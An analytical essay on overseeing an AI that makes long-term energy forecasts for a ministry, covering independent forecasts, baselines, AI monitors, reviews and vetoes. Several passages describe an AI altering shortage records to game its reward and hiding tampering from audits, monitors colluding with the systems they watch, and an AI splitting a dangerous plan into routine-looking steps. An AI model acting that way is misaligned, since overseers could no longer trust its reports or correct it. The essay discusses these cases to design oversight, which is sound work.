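The analyst's errors may also become less useful once the analyst starts consulting the AI. Suppose ten analysts make independent errors, each with a variance of 1.56, so that their average forecast has an error variance of 0.16. If each moves halfway towards the forecast of an AI whose error has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to theirs, each analyst's error variance falls to 0.64. But the error variance of their average rises to 0.29, because every forecast now includes half the AI's error. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice improved individuals' accuracy but harmed the crowd's.

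The ministry can avoid this by recording the analysts' forecasts before they see the AI's. How the analysts use the AI afterwards also matters. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted people who forecast with a language model into those who mostly adopted its answers, those who used it to check their own first guess, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. An analyst who adopts the AI's answers unchanged adds no independent information, though the ministry might still record the result as human review.

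### Overseers built on other methods

The ministry could check the AI's forecasts with a model based on engineering or economic accounts, rather than with a person or a second language model. Such a model could catch impossible forecasts, much as conservation laws constrain a physical climate model. If the AI forecasts twelve running reactors in year nine, but the country has building crews for only two at a time and each reactor takes six years, the accounts would show that something is wrong. They would be little help in predicting whether voters will still support nuclear power by then.

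A model that predicts long-term outcomes directly could catch compounding error. Suppose an AI's monthly forecasts overestimate demand growth by 0.05 percentage points. After 120 months, the chained forecast would put demand about 6% too high. A model that estimates ten-year growth from past ten-year periods doesn't compound monthly errors. It will often be less accurate overall, but its errors come mainly from scarce data, and there is no obvious reason for them to match the AI's.

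A baseline can flag unusual forecasts. If demand has never grown by more than 30% in a decade and the AI forecasts 80%, the ministry should ask the AI for its reasons. This could catch an AI that keeps making confident forecasts past the predictability limit, where the baseline would be more accurate. It would also flag a correct forecast of a real break from the past, such as a boom in data centres, so the ministry should investigate flagged forecasts rather than automatically reject them. Anyone can calculate a baseline, and no argument from the AI can change it.

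An AI trained on other data could catch errors that come from gaps in the first AI's data. If the main system was trained mostly on news and learned from official opening dates, one trained on maintenance logs and construction records might learn that reactors of a certain design usually open late. The results on shared errors suggest that the ministry should test whether the two systems differ, rather than assume they do because they have different makers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes. The ministry could do this with questions that resolve within a year, though the correlation between the systems' errors might be different at ten years.

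### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

These overseers can all compare one forecast with another. A strategy is harder to oversee because many of its decisions depend on one another. Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways a company could use AI to plan strategy. An "AI adviser" simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends some of them, but people decide and then evaluate the results. It also has to explain how a decision would improve something they can understand, such as how selling a product at a loss would increase market share. An "AI CEO" chooses a whole long-term strategy. Its users would have to trust it blindly, because the strategy might have no short explanation and might pay off only if the company follows it to the end.

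An AI adviser to the ministry might recommend wind farms because it expects energy storage to get cheaper, and give its predicted price for each of the next three years. An AI chief executive might tell the ministry to buy farmland in year two and close a port in year four, explaining only that this leads to the best outcome. The plan might still be right. In chess, the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies.

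Barak and Edelman argue that such a system should be compared with people who have AI help, rather than with unaided people. They imagine one company run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the second company to remain competitive, mainly because better information processing has diminishing returns at long horizons. They also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. An AI might therefore be able to explain a strategy that no person could have devised.

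Oversight works best when people can check the product itself. An engineer, for example, can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. But Barak and Edelman themselves define long-term strategies partly as ones that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries them out. The ministry can check an adviser's facts and the consistency of the argument, but not the forecast for year ten on which the argument depends. Requiring explanations lets people catch some of the errors in a strategy, but it may also rule out the best strategies if those are too complicated to explain.

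The essay bases its claim that such strategies offer little advantage partly on the cognitive test scores of Swedish men, among whom chief executives of large companies scored below doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, companies would choose executives from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average, rather than from around 0.85 standard deviations above it. They consider it implausible that companies would overlook better candidates, given how much they pay their chief executives.

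Kosoy objected that moderately high scores show only that such tests stop being a useful measure at that level, because people beyond it have cognitive strengths in different areas. She listed business acumen, charisma and military genius as skills the argument seems to dismiss. Another commenter added that companies don't select executives perfectly and that experience matters too.

A rough calculation supports part of each position. If large companies choose the top 0.1% of people by overall suitability, those people are on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. An average test score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean then implies a correlation of about 0.25 between test scores and suitability (0.85 ÷ 3.4). So the tests measure only a small part of what companies look for, as Barak and Edelman argue. But the rest could consist of other abilities, such as judging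 people or spotting opportunities, that AI might also acquire. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250, which is hard to explain if the tested abilities hardly matter to the job.

### Relying on AI to check AI

Barak and Edelman suggest building AI systems that pursue only short-term goals and using them to monitor other AI systems. One commenter replied that people would then depend on AI for protection. If AI is far better than people at short tasks, people will need its help to notice and contain harmful behaviour by other AI systems. If many systems have goals that their developers didn't intend, the monitors may have such goals too, and may help the systems they monitor. The error calculation above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that forecasters make honest mistakes.

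Short-term goals can also be hard to state correctly. In an exchange about hacking in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak argued that attackers and defenders would both have AI tools, so the balance between them would not necessarily shift. Kosoy replied that people can't easily use short-term AI to strengthen their position if even short-term goals are hard to specify, and that this, not the balance, was the point.

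Short-horizon systems might also interfere with the measurements people use to judge them. Suppose the ministry rewards an AI for keeping the number of recorded shortages low in the month after each change it makes to the grid. The AI could prevent shortages, or it could alter the software that records them. A year later, an audit uncovers altered records, and the developers penalise the AI for them in training. This might teach the AI to leave the records alone, or to alter them only in ways that an audit a year later won't find. In the second case, the AI has to plan at least a year ahead, even though its developers only wanted it to do a one-month task.

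The commenter who described this mechanism made a wild guess that it had about a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Another participant replied that companies would notice and act, because a system that deceives its owner costs the owner money, as a dishonest employee would. The participant added that AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, which is difficult. Others answered that the easiest response is for companies to train away each problem they find, which could remove the visible cases without showing whether the cause was gone.

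This gives the ministry a reason to keep at least some checks that don't depend on AI. Inspectors can read electricity meters and count finished turbines. They would probably be worse than an AI at forecasting demand, but the AI can't improve its score by changing what they report. The checks would still miss anything inspectors can't observe directly, such as whether the AI is giving its best forecast.

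### Reversible plans, reviews and vetoes

An overseer who can't judge a ten-year forecast today may be able to judge it in year three, provided the ministry can still change its plans. In the earlier example, nuclear plants would be €4 billion better than wind if electricity demand doubled and €2 billion worse if it didn't. Demand had a 30% chance of doubling, so wind was the better choice without more information. Now suppose the ministry can postpone part of the decision for three years, and that by then applications to connect data centres to the grid will show with 80% accuracy whether demand will double.

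The indicator will point to doubling in 38% of cases (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Switching to nuclear in those cases is worth 0.24 × €4 billion − 0.14 × €2 billion, or €0.68 billion on average. The ministry should pay up to that much to keep the nuclear option open, for example by reserving a site and retaining engineers. Nobody has to predict better than the AI, because the new information comes from events. However, the ministry gains less by waiting if the AI's forecast is already accurate, and some projects can't be postponed or reversed at a reasonable cost.

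Review dates work best if the ministry decides beforehand what would count as a bad sign. It could ask the AI for ten early indicators, such as the price of storage in year two, each with a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. It could then hold a full review if five or more of the true values fall outside their ranges. If the indicators are independent, a well-calibrated AI would miss two on average and have only a 3% chance of triggering a review. A badly overconfident AI, whose ranges contain the true value only half the time, would have a 62% chance.

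In practice, one recession could make many of the indicators miss their forecasts together, so false alarms would be more common than this. An AI can also predict the first three years well and still be wrong about year ten. The ministry should at least choose some indicators of slow changes, such as the maintenance backlog or the number of engineers in training, because predicting prices well would be little evidence that the AI can predict these.

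A veto is the most powerful form of oversight, but it can also lose the most value by blocking good proposals. Suppose 90% of the AI's proposals are good, and the analyst vetoes half of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 proposals, the analyst blocks 5 bad ones and 18 good ones. The veto is worthwhile only if an average bad proposal does more than 3.6 times as much harm as an average good one does good. If the AI improves until 99% of its proposals are good, and the analyst's veto rates stay the same, that ratio has to exceed about 40.

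For monthly adjustments to the grid, the ratio is probably close to 1, and the analyst's veto would make things worse, as people did with the hotel reviews. The ratio could be far above 40 for a plan that risks a reactor accident or makes it impossible to replace the AI later. The ministry could limit the veto to such decisions. It could also let the analyst delay a proposal for a month while others look for errors, so that each mistaken objection would do much less harm. An AI trying to avoid oversight might then divide a dangerous plan into steps that each look routine, so someone would also have to review their combined effect.

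A veto over goals needs a different test. If parliament blocks the flooding of the valley because it thinks the move would be unfair to the people who live there, it hasn't made a forecasting error, even if its decision makes electricity more expensive. But people can present a prediction as a value. A member of parliament who opposes the plan only because they expect the dam to fail is making a forecast, and the ministry should compare that forecast with the AI's and the engineers'.
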